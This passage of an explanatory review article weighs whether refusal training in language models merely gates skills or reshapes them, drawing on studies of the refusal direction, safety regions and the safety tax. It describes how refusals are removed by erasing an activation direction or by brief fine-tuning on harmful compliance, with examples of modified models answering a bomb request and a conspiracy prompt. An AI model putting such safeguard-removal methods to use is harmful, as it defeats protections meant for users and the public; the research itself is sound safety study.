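# Does safety training filter a language model's skills or reshape them? The gating and coupling accounts

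## What refusal training does, and why its effect on skill is disputed

Refusal training is the part of a language model's later training that teaches it to decline requests its developer judges harmful, such as a request for help with a weapon or with an attack on a computer network. Some researchers think it only determines which requests the model will fulfill and leaves its ability to carry out the others unchanged. Others think that ability changes too. The disagreement is empirical, and developers already assume one answer or the other whenever they interpret safety test scores.

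### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes, and training adjusts them.

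In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token a little better. Most of the model's grasp of facts, languages and computer code starts here, since good prediction depends on them. But a pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one, it may continue with four more, as if it were writing an exam paper. In instruction training, the developer trains the model further on requests paired with good answers, until it reliably tries to carry out what is asked. Refusal training then adds cases in which the good answer is to decline.

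Much of this later work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, people compare the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Their choices are used to train a second model, which assigns a numerical reward to any output, and the first model is then trained towards outputs that receive high rewards. The usual algorithms also penalise large departures from what the model produced before. If the people comparing outputs prefer a polite refusal to working instructions, refusals become more likely.

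In practice the stages are less distinct than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes in one sentence how "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining, to produce an assistant that fits the company's published values. Training for helpfulness and training for refusal both belong to this broad post-training stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training techniques, and lists mathematics, coding and autonomous operation among the areas of fastest progress. So we can't assume that training this late in the process is too light to affect a model's skills, though the fact that post-training can add skill doesn't mean it also removes any.

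### Competence and willingness

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he is distracted or the room is badly lit, he will get some vases wrong, but nobody concludes that he has lost the ability. His competence is distinct from his performance on a given day.

Refusing is a special case of performing badly. Suppose Kevin dislikes a dealer who brings him a hundred vases, and he agrees to look at only twenty. He judges eighteen of them correctly. If the dealer counts every vase without a verdict as a failure, Kevin scores 18 per cent. That score is the product of his willingness *w* (the share of vases he attempts, 0.2) and his competence *c* (his success rate on the vases he attempts, 0.9).

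*score = w × c*

The same holds for a language model on any test that counts a refusal as a failure. The score alone does not determine the two factors. Someone who judged ninety vases and got eighteen right would also score 18 per cent, with *w* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2. Even the list of attempts can mislead, because if Kevin chose the twenty easiest vases, 0.9 would overstate his skill.

Harding and Sharadin base their definition of a capability on this distinction. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", under at least some workable set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt. The idea comes from a philosophical tradition, going back to G. E. Moore, that analyses what a person can do as what they would do if they chose to. "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition does not require a model to have intentions. An output counts as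 an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was aimed at that task.

They also propose a test for whether an output is an attempt at the task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer 58 when 24 replaces 23, but should still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of" 23 and 34. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gets the original sum right, but it fails the first half of the test, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A stock refusal fails in the same way, because it stays the same when the details of the request change. The evaluator then discards the outputs that are not attempts and measures the success rate of the rest.

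This procedure is least reliable when refusal training is most effective, because fewer attempts provide less evidence. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any capability that a model "tries" only on a narrow range of inputs. They also consider a model that never attempts the harmful task under any prompt, which was a hypothetical case when they wrote. It could still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, even though one would want to say that training had removed the ability. They suggest amending the definition to require that some route to success be practically available to the model. For a text model, this means having a real probability of producing the text in question. Under the amended definition, a model that always refuses lacks the capability even if its competence, *c*, is unchanged.

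The dispute over refusal training is about *c*, but when *w* is zero, testing the unmodified model cannot reveal *c*. Someone has to change the model first, for example by training it further. Harding and Sharadin count a model with new weights as a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is good when the extra training was very small compared with all the training before it.

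### The two accounts

According to the **gating account**, refusal training makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks but doesn't change its skill at them. Removing the refusals would therefore give access to the full skill of the baseline model, the model before refusal training.

On the **coupling account**, refusal training changes a model's skills as well as its willingness to use them, because the weight changes that produce refusals also alter computations the skills depend on. Removing the refusals would therefore leave the model with different skills from the baseline model's, and probably weaker ones.

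In Kevin's terms, the gating account describes a man who has closed his shop but can still judge glazes. The coupling account describes a man who learned to turn dealers away by no longer looking closely at glazes, and who now can't look closely even when he wants to. A dealer who is turned away can't tell which man he has met. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may be doing radically different computations. This is one reason researchers also look inside models, for example at the refusal direction, a line in a model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ. Another reason is that a model's behaviour only starts to provide evidence for one account over the other once somebody has got past the refusals.

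Harding and Sharadin side with the gating account. They argue that "for most capabilities" RLHF changes how often a model tries, but not whether it succeeds when it tries. The qualification is right, because refusal training could damage one skill and not another, and the damage could be two per cent or fifty.

### Goal-neutral competence

The gating account rests on the view that skill is goal-neutral, so the same planning ability could serve a good end or a bad one equally well. The best-known statement of this view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, and claims that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a superb planner might want only to count the grains of sand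 on the island of Boracay. The forum post *arguing orthogonality published form* suggests "efficiency" as a better word for what the thesis describes, which shows how little moral content the notion has.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have complicated motivations, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice.

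This footnote limits what a refusal-trained model could show about the orthogonality thesis. If the coupling account is right, and every known way of training a model to refuse also reduces some skill, that would not refute the thesis, which says only that a highly skilled agent with the other goal could exist. A better training method might produce one. If gating is right, there are pairs of models that are equally competent but differ in which requests they serve. This fits the thesis but illustrates it only in a small way, because declining some requests is very different from having a different final goal, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot has final goals at all. Bostrom notes that for an agent to "have" a motivation, the motivation may need to be integrated with its decision-making, and a trained habit of refusing might not meet that standard.

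The gating account requires more than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies only that a skilled refuser and a skilled complier are both possible. It also requires that, in an actual network, a modest amount of training can turn one into the other without affecting the skill. That is a claim about particular networks and training methods, and someone who accepts everything in Bostrom's paper could still reject it.

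### A gate that is certainly a gate

A developer can also block harmful requests by placing a filter around the model. This doesn't change the weights, so there is no dispute about its effect on the model's skill. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 release included Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, which have "identical model weights" but different safeguards.

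Anthropic describes a two-step check for cybersecurity requests. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output) and flags anything that appears related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses the flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios had described similar rerouting in June for the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

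The filter has a large effect on scores. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a set of Firefox bugs that Mozilla has since patched. Fable 5.1 runs on the same weights, but Anthropic gives no cybersecurity results for it because, it says, the filter fires so consistently in these tests that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A score for Fable would therefore reflect Opus 4.8's abilities rather than those of Fable's own weights.

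Harding and Sharadin say the filter "masks" an ability that the model keeps, a term they take from the literature on human abilities. A person who can break vases keeps that ability even when the vase at hand is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. They count the weights and architecture as the model and treat a filter as part of the conditions under which it runs, so the answer to "can Fable 5.1 do this?" differs between the deployed system and the model inside it.

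It would be a mistake, though, to take Mythos 5.1 for a model without refusal training. Anthropic does write at one point that it "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities", but the same document records that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models. Relaxing the outside filter leaves in place whatever refusal training did to the weights, and it is only this that the gating and coupling accounts disagree about. (A third kind of safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text, works earlier still, by keeping the skill from forming.)

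### What hangs on the answer

The dispute most immediately affects how to interpret safety tests. Before a release, developers test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, and a model that refuses will score badly even if it has the skill to help. If gating is right, the low score is almost no evidence about the danger, because anyone who gets past the refusals can use the baseline model's full skill. If coupling is right, part of the low score reflects a real loss of skill. The question matters more now that test results are closer to the level that would cause concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

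Anthropic's trials with human experts and some of its automated biology tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so it took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of the model, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. This snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, too few in Anthropic's view to affect the conclusions. Testers also found that the model gave overconfident plans and figures that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic says these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the two versions differ in more than their willingness to answer, although an earlier snapshot might differ from the final one for reasons unrelated to refusal.

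Small differences of this kind can matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and it considers a result notable above 0.80. The lower score clears that threshold by only 0.01, so a slight difference in skill between the helpful-only version and the released model would be enough to put them on opposite sides of it. If refusal training tends to reduce skill, testing the helpful-only version is the cautious choice, because the error then overstates the danger. Testing only the refusing model risks understating the danger, and under the gating account that error could be very large.

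The dispute also matters for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. An outside filter runs on the developer's own servers, so whoever downloads the weights gets only the model as trained. Theft has the same result, which is why Anthropic counts security against the theft of weights among its protections. Harding and Sharadin, relying on work from 2023, describe the effects of RLHF as easy to undo with further training, even unintentionally. If that still holds and gating is right, a developer who publishes the weights of a refusing model should judge the release as though it were publishing the baseline model. If coupling is right, some of the protection stays in the weights, though how much has to be measured, and it lasts only until somebody trains the missing skill back in.

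## The gating account: an intact competence behind a filter

Pretraining builds most of a language model's skills. Refusal training comes late, uses far less text, and rewards the model for declining certain requests. It doesn't reward the model for knowing less chemistry, and the usual penalty on large departures from earlier outputs discourages sweeping changes. According to the gating account, the smallest change that meets these conditions affects when the model answers and leaves its skills intact.

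Some evidence about how models change during training fits this account. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used published snapshots of OLMo-3, a model with seven billion weights, to track the pattern in its activations that separates morally loaded text from neutral text. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the pattern already had a similarity of 0.869 to its final pretrained form (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), and by the end of pretraining the similarity was 0.999. The first stage of post-training turned the pattern by about 40 degrees, and the later stages left it there. At all 25 snapshots, a simple classifier could still tell the two kinds of text apart without error.

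So post-training didn't rebuild this content. But forty degrees is a large rotation, and "later training changes little" is true here only in the sense that the information stayed available. Moral content is also very different from a skill like writing an exploit, so the result may not extend to such skills.

The gating account can mean either of two things. The *separate-component claim* is that part of the network handles only refusal and could be removed without affecting anything else. The *independence claim* is weaker. It is that the model's skill does not depend on refusal, whatever refusal consists of and however widely it is spread through the network.

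### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for the gating account concerns a single direction in a model's activations. As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token (4,096 numbers in OLMo-3), and each layer adds to the values in that list. Later layers compute from the result, so the model can treat a request for a bomb differently from a request for a cake only if their lists differ.

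Suppose the activations at the end of a prompt were lists of just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) over many harmful requests and (1, 2) over many harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 0), an arrow along the first axis. This difference is the refusal direction. In a real model the arrow has components along thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

Erasing the direction means deleting the part of each activation that lies along it. In the example, (5, 2) and (1, 2) both become (0, 2). In general, if *r* is the arrow scaled to length one and *x* is an activation, the erased activation is

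*x′ = x − (x · r) r*

where *x · r* measures how far *x* extends along the arrow. Later layers can then no longer use that line to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, while everything off the line survives. Adding the direction has the opposite effect. (1, 2) plus (4, 0) is (5, 2), so a harmless request now has the activations of a typical harmful one.

Both operations test whether the direction causes refusals. If a model stops refusing when the direction is erased, its refusals depended on it. If the model starts refusing harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, when the direction is added, the direction is enough to produce a refusal. And if the model's other scores don't change after the erasure, its other skills did not depend on the direction.

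### Thirteen models before and after

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran these tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction cut refusals sharply. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

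They then ran standard tests on each model with and without the direction. MMLU covers general knowledge, GSM8K covers school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows percentage scores for six of the 13 models before and after the erasure.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
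| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Except on TruthfulQA, Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish most of the changes from noise. The main exceptions were Yi 34B, which lost a little over a point on MMLU and on a test of common-sense reasoning, and Qwen 7B, which lost about an eighth of its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test. GSM8K scores fell by an average of 0.8 points across all 13 models, and Qwen 7B accounts for more than half of that.

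The Qwen 7B result could be removal damage, meaning skill lost to the method of removing refusal, so it doesn't show that refusal training had damaged the model's mathematics. Three interventions on Llama-3 8B all cut refusals to 1 per cent or less, but they raised the model's prediction error on text it had produced from 0.195 to 0.213, 0.273 and 0.441. The refusal training was the same in every case, so the differences must come from the interventions.

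The drop on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. All 13 models scored lower after the erasure, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the benchmark's questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, where a model that refuses readily might well behave differently from one that doesn't. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the modified version offered reasons why a government might hide the truth.

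On this test, objecting to a false premise is part of getting the answer right. A defender of the gating account can call the model's new behavior a change in willingness, since it has only stopped objecting to things. But if truthfulness counts as a skill, part of it depended on the refusal direction, and the independence claim fails for that part.

The independence claim holds up well on the other tests. Their scores are hard to reconcile with a coupling account on which general knowledge or arithmetic depends on the refusal direction. However, the tests consist of questions that the models weren't refusing in the first place, and for harmful requests Arditi and colleagues checked whether the answers were unsafe, not whether they were any good. When they asked the modified Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it suggested baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the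 ingredients of a bath bomb. The model had become willing to answer, but nobody can tell from this response whether it ever knew how to make a bomb.

The claim that the filter is a separate component has less support. Many parts of a network can write to the same direction, so a direction needn't correspond to any one part. In some models, the direction also doesn't account for all of refusal. With the developer's default safety instructions, the modified Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4 per cent of a set of harmful requests, compared with 62.9 per cent without those instructions. Qwen models showed no such gap. Arditi and colleagues present their work as an "existence proof" of such a direction, and say it may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

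### Recognising harm and declining to help

A model has to register harm before it can decline a harmful request, and a single difference of averages could mix the recognition of harm with the refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying the harmful requests that three chat models answered and the harmless ones they refused.

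They compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model had answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. So the activations seem to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1.

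Pushing the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction represents declining more than any judgement about the request.

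This causal result is less secure than the rest. Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on newer models and found a clear effect in a Qwen model, where pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed a third of the replies. But in Llama 3.1 8B, an apparent effect did not reproduce in a stricter version of the test that compared it with random pushes of the same size.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the models further on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the internal measure of harmfulness barely moved. This supports the independence claim for the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It is much weaker evidence about the ability to carry the requests out, because a model could recognise a harmful request without being able to fulfil it. The extra training reduced refusal, so it also can't show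 the effect of training the models to refuse.

### Whether the control is new

If refusal training adds a gate to a finished network, the gate should be missing from the pretrained, or base, model. Studies of different models have reached different conclusions about whether it is.

In OLMo-3 the gate does look new. Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests and compared it with the refusal direction of the finished chat model. The similarity was 0.155. Random directions matched to the same activations rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model had only a faint precursor. The chat model's refusal direction also lies in a part of the activations that varies very little across inputs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is a thin control that post-training writes into a spare channel, and that this is why it is so easy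 to remove.

Reblitz-Richardson also swapped activations between matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in OLMo-3 to see which information the model's refusals depended on. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the pattern that carries moral content, whereas that pattern carried about two-thirds of the effect on the model's explicit moral judgements. Of the findings here, this comes closest to the separate-component claim, but the contrast is only suggestive because the experiment used 42 pairs and the confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero.

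Other results for OLMo-3 fit less well with the idea that refusal is a separate component. Many parts of the network write to the refusal direction. The largest contributor among the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) accounts for 11.7 per cent of the total, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the direction for moral judgement, refusals of harmful requests rose from 62 to 74 per cent, which should not have happened if refusal were separate from the rest of the network.

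Erasing a single direction took refusals from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy on a test of moral judgement also fell from 75 to 60.4 per cent, a loss of seven of the 48 scenarios, while erasing random directions of the same size left it at about 75 per cent. At half strength, the erasure lowered Llama's score by four scenarios without reducing refusals. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, erasing the direction changed accuracy on the test no more than erasing random directions did.

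Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal draws on broad moral content in Llama but mostly on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3. The test was small, with 48 scenarios, and covered only one ability, moral judgement. But that ability got worse when refusal was removed, which the independence claim rules out.

Other base models seem to have a refusal mechanism before any refusal training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three of them 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48 per cent on average, against 90 per cent for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, erasing the refusal direction taken from the chat model also stopped the base model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two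 models.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests, and erasing the direction did not stop the refusals. These were often short and blunt, while the chat version gave long, moralising explanations. LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three whose pretraining text clearly predates ChatGPT. The other two models' pretraining text may contain chatbot refusals, and Gemma 2's developers filtered out material they considered unsafe. Commenters on the post argued that such models are no longer "base" models in the old sense, but a reply reports that Pythia 12B, which had no such treatment, also refused 13 per cent of harmful requests.

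Similarly, Arditi and colleagues found that in four model families, the chat model's refusal direction already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base model. They suggest that safety training puts an existing feature to a new use. This needn't contradict the figure of 0.155, because the measurements come from different models and different positions in the prompt. A base model that represents harm but has no consistent tendency to refuse could also produce both results.

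The gating account is compatible with refusal training either adding a new mechanism or turning up an existing one, which may be an even smaller change. The second possibility is harder to reconcile with the claim that refusal is a separate component, because if training reuses a feature that pretraining built for some other purpose, refusal shares parts with whatever else uses that feature. Refusals also make a base model's scores harder to interpret. A base model that refuses half of the harmful requests has a willingness well below 1, so its raw score on harmful tasks understates its competence and is a poor baseline unless corrected for refusals.

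### Several directions, one effect

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. A request may be incomplete, ask for something a text model can't do, or treat the model as if it were a person. Hawasly, Boughorbel and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the directions were far apart. Their similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated, although the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92.

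But pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. It refused more harmful and harmless requests alike, and with a strong enough push it refused nearly everything. The direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. One produced confused requests for more detail, another moral disapproval, and another reminders that the model isn't human.

To see why, Hawasly and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they listed the thousand features most closely associated with refusal. At a middle layer of Gemma, 517 features appeared on all 11 lists. A shared core this large would explain why the directions act alike, and the more specialised features would explain the differences in style.

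Erasing directions had less uniform effects. On one test, unmodified Gemma refused half of the harmful requests. Erasing the directions for crime and hate speech eliminated these refusals, while erasing most of the directions unrelated to safety left the refusal rate between a third and a half. In Llama, no direction had much effect when erased, and the model still refused between 35 and 64 per cent of harmful requests. Hawasly and colleagues suspect that Llama has redundant routes to refusal. These results and Reblitz-Richardson's, also for Llama 3.1, are hard to reconcile with the view that refusal is one removable part.

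A core of several hundred features with a long tail of others isn't a separate component in any ordinary sense. This doesn't undermine the independence claim, which doesn't require refusal to be simple. But Hawasly and colleagues' experiments don't support that claim either, because they measure whether and how the models refuse and don't test the models' skill at the tasks.

### From "easy to remove" to "never touched"

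The popular argument for the gating account is that a tiny change switches off refusal and hardly affects the model's scores, so refusal training can't have changed anything except the switch.

Arditi and colleagues compared the chat model with its refusal direction erased to the same model unmodified, which they call the baseline. But that baseline had already been through refusal training. The relevant baseline for the gating account is the model before refusal training, and they didn't test its skills.

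Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems before refusal training. If the gating account is right, it still solves 80 after the training, and 80 after the refusal direction is erased. Suppose instead that the training cost it some skill, so that it solves only 70 afterwards. It still solves 70 after the erasure, because removing one direction from the activations doesn't undo what training changed elsewhere in the weights. Erasure leaves the score unchanged in both cases, but the recovered fraction, which divides the score after erasure by the original 80, is 1 in the first case and 0.875 in the second.

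If a model's refusals are easy to remove, its willingness to answer is easy to restore, but safety training may still have changed its skills.

The conclusion follows from the evidence only if the thing removed was all that refusal training changed. A defender of the gating account can give reasons to believe this. Refusal training isn't meant to lower skill, the change that undoes refusal is small, and it would be odd for training to leave a tidy switch in one place and scattered damage in others. These reasons are fair, but they only make the premise plausible. Refusal training adjusts weights throughout the network, and the small size of the change that reverses its most visible result doesn't show how far the other weights moved.

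The same gap weakens the argument for the coupling account. A score like Qwen 7B's in mathematics could fall after the erasure because refusal training had tied the skill to refusing, or because the erasure caused damage unrelated to refusal training. Later comparisons of removal methods bear on this question. The "wrapper" experiments, in which researchers suppress a known skill and then try to restore it, come closer to testing the missing premise. The direct test for refusal would compare the refusal-removed model with a model that had the same instruction training but no refusal training, using tasks that the safety-trained model declines.

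## The coupling account: safety training that reshapes competence

People who hold the coupling account often describe safety and skill as "entangled", but the word covers three claims that need different evidence.

The *shared-parts claim* is that refusal and skill use some of the same weights, neurons or directions. The *general-skill claim* is that refusal training raises or lowers a model's skill at all kinds of tasks, including those it has no reason to refuse. The *targeted-skill claim* is that refusal training changes a model's skill at the tasks it learns to decline and leaves its other skills roughly unchanged.

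The shared-parts claim is compatible with the gating account, because training could suppress one use of a shared part while leaving its other uses intact. It contradicts only the separate-component claim, which holds that some part of the network handles refusal and nothing else.

Both claims about skill contradict the gating account for the skills they cover. A general loss would be easy to notice because it would lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. A model could lose much of its skill at writing exploits, however, and still do as well as ever at general knowledge and school mathematics, so a targeted loss would be harder to notice.

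### The search for a safety region

If one part of the network handled only refusal, researchers should be able to find that part, and different search methods should find the same one.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion weights each. They subtracted each model's weights before alignment from its weights afterwards, then used a standard decomposition to split the difference into directions, ranked by how far the weights moved along them. If the directions of greatest change spanned a safety subspace, they should matter a great deal when further training makes the model more harmful, and very little when it teaches the model mathematics.

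Ponkshe and colleagues trained the aligned models further on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data. They then kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along the alignment directions, and compared the result with keeping the part along random directions. When the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on the mixture and the strongest half of the alignment directions was kept, it scored 55 per cent on GSM8K and was rated 1.80 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. With random halves, it scored 52 or 53 per cent and was rated 1.63 or 1.68. Keeping the alignment directions therefore made the model both better at mathematics and more harmful than keeping random ones. They conclude that changes along the alignment directions have large effects of all kinds, and that these directions aren't specific to safety.

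Their results are less uniform for the largest Qwen model. Keeping the strongest quarter of the directions raised its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.56, compared with 1.40 or 1.41 for random directions, while mathematics scores were 75 per cent in every case. This is a small sign of something specific to safety, in one model at one setting.

They also compared the main directions of different weight changes. Alignment and harmful training push a model's safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their weight changes should overlap the most. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was instead between harmful training and mathematics training.

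A model can process harmful and harmless requests with mostly the same machinery and still distinguish them along one direction in which activations vary little. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues compared dominant directions, the ones that account for most of the variation. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction lies where activations vary very little, so such a comparison could easily miss it.

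Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested other researchers' methods for locating "safety regions". Each method scores the parts of a network by how much they contribute to safe answers on a dataset, then selects the highest-scoring parts. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests and divided the number of parts selected for all ten by the number selected for at least one. A ratio of 1 means that the method selected the same region for every dataset.

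The score fell between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings. One method, which examines small add-on weight matrices instead of the model's own weights, scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the reported results of a method that selects whole layers. They describe the overlap as low to moderate, but the score can be low even when the selections share most of their neurons. If ten selections of 100 neurons shared 60 neurons and no others, the score would be 60 shared neurons divided by 460 distinct ones, or 0.13. The 0.62 that a neuron-level method scored on Llama 2 7B is therefore considerable agreement.

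When Li and colleagues removed the neurons that the same method selected for harmless requests, the agreement score dropped from 0.62 to 0.16. So the neurons the datasets shared were disproportionately ones that harmless requests also use, and the rest varied by dataset. Li and colleagues allow that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it. Either way, the evidence supports the shared-parts claim and counts against a separate refusal component, though it doesn't measure a loss of skill.

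### Sharing neurons without sharing a direction

Two behaviours can use the same neurons without interfering with each other. Suppose a layer in a tiny network has two neurons. In later layers, the sum of their activations determines how strongly the network leans towards refusing, and the first activation minus the second determines how well it reasons.

Refusal and reasoning can share every neuron in a network and still be changed separately. Suppose a network has two neurons, with refusal read along the direction (1, 1), as the sum of their activations, and reasoning along (1, −1), as the first activation minus the second. Activations of (3, 1) give a refusal reading of 4 and a reasoning reading of 2. Adding 2 to both neurons gives (5, 3), which raises the refusal reading to 8 and leaves the reasoning reading at 2, because the directions are at right angles and a change along one doesn't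 affect the other. Switching off the first neuron instead gives (0, 1), and both readings fall, to 1 and −1, so anyone who studied this network one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the two behaviours can't be separated.

In a real network, the safety and reasoning directions need not be exactly perpendicular. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, estimated the angle between them in Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion weights. They took the safety direction from the average difference in activations between refusals and compliant replies to the same 520 harmful requests, and the reasoning direction from the average difference between correct and incorrect solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. After a correction for activations varying more along some axes than others, the similarity between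 the two directions averaged about 0.13 in absolute value and was negative throughout the middle and later layers. In those layers, ten steps towards better reasoning come with roughly 1.3 steps away from refusing.

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a small but systematic negative effect that helps to explain why these two models refuse less after training on harmless reasoning data. But their reasoning direction may partly reflect style, because the correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own. The experiment also measures how reasoning training affects refusal, whereas the coupling account concerns how refusal training affects skill. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the geometry suggests that pushing a model towards refusal would also push it slightly away from good reasoning, but the study did not test this.

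As a remedy, they repeated the reasoning training with a penalty on movement along the safety direction. The models went back to refusing and their reasoning scores held up, which suggests that refusal and reasoning can be separated. An earlier study by Yan and colleagues had switched off the neurons that serve both behaviours, which damaged both, as in the two-neuron example. Whether shared neurons lead to damage in both behaviours therefore depends on the intervention.

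### The safety tax

If safety behavior and skills share parts of a model, safety training could reduce those skills, but only test scores can show whether it does. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a training method meant to avoid such a loss. It defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, a comparison that the erasure experiments lacked.

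The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Its main subject was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a Qwen chat model on worked solutions. That training raised the model's average score on three hard mathematics and science tests from 40.76 to 63.40 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmful questions the model answered harmfully from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent.

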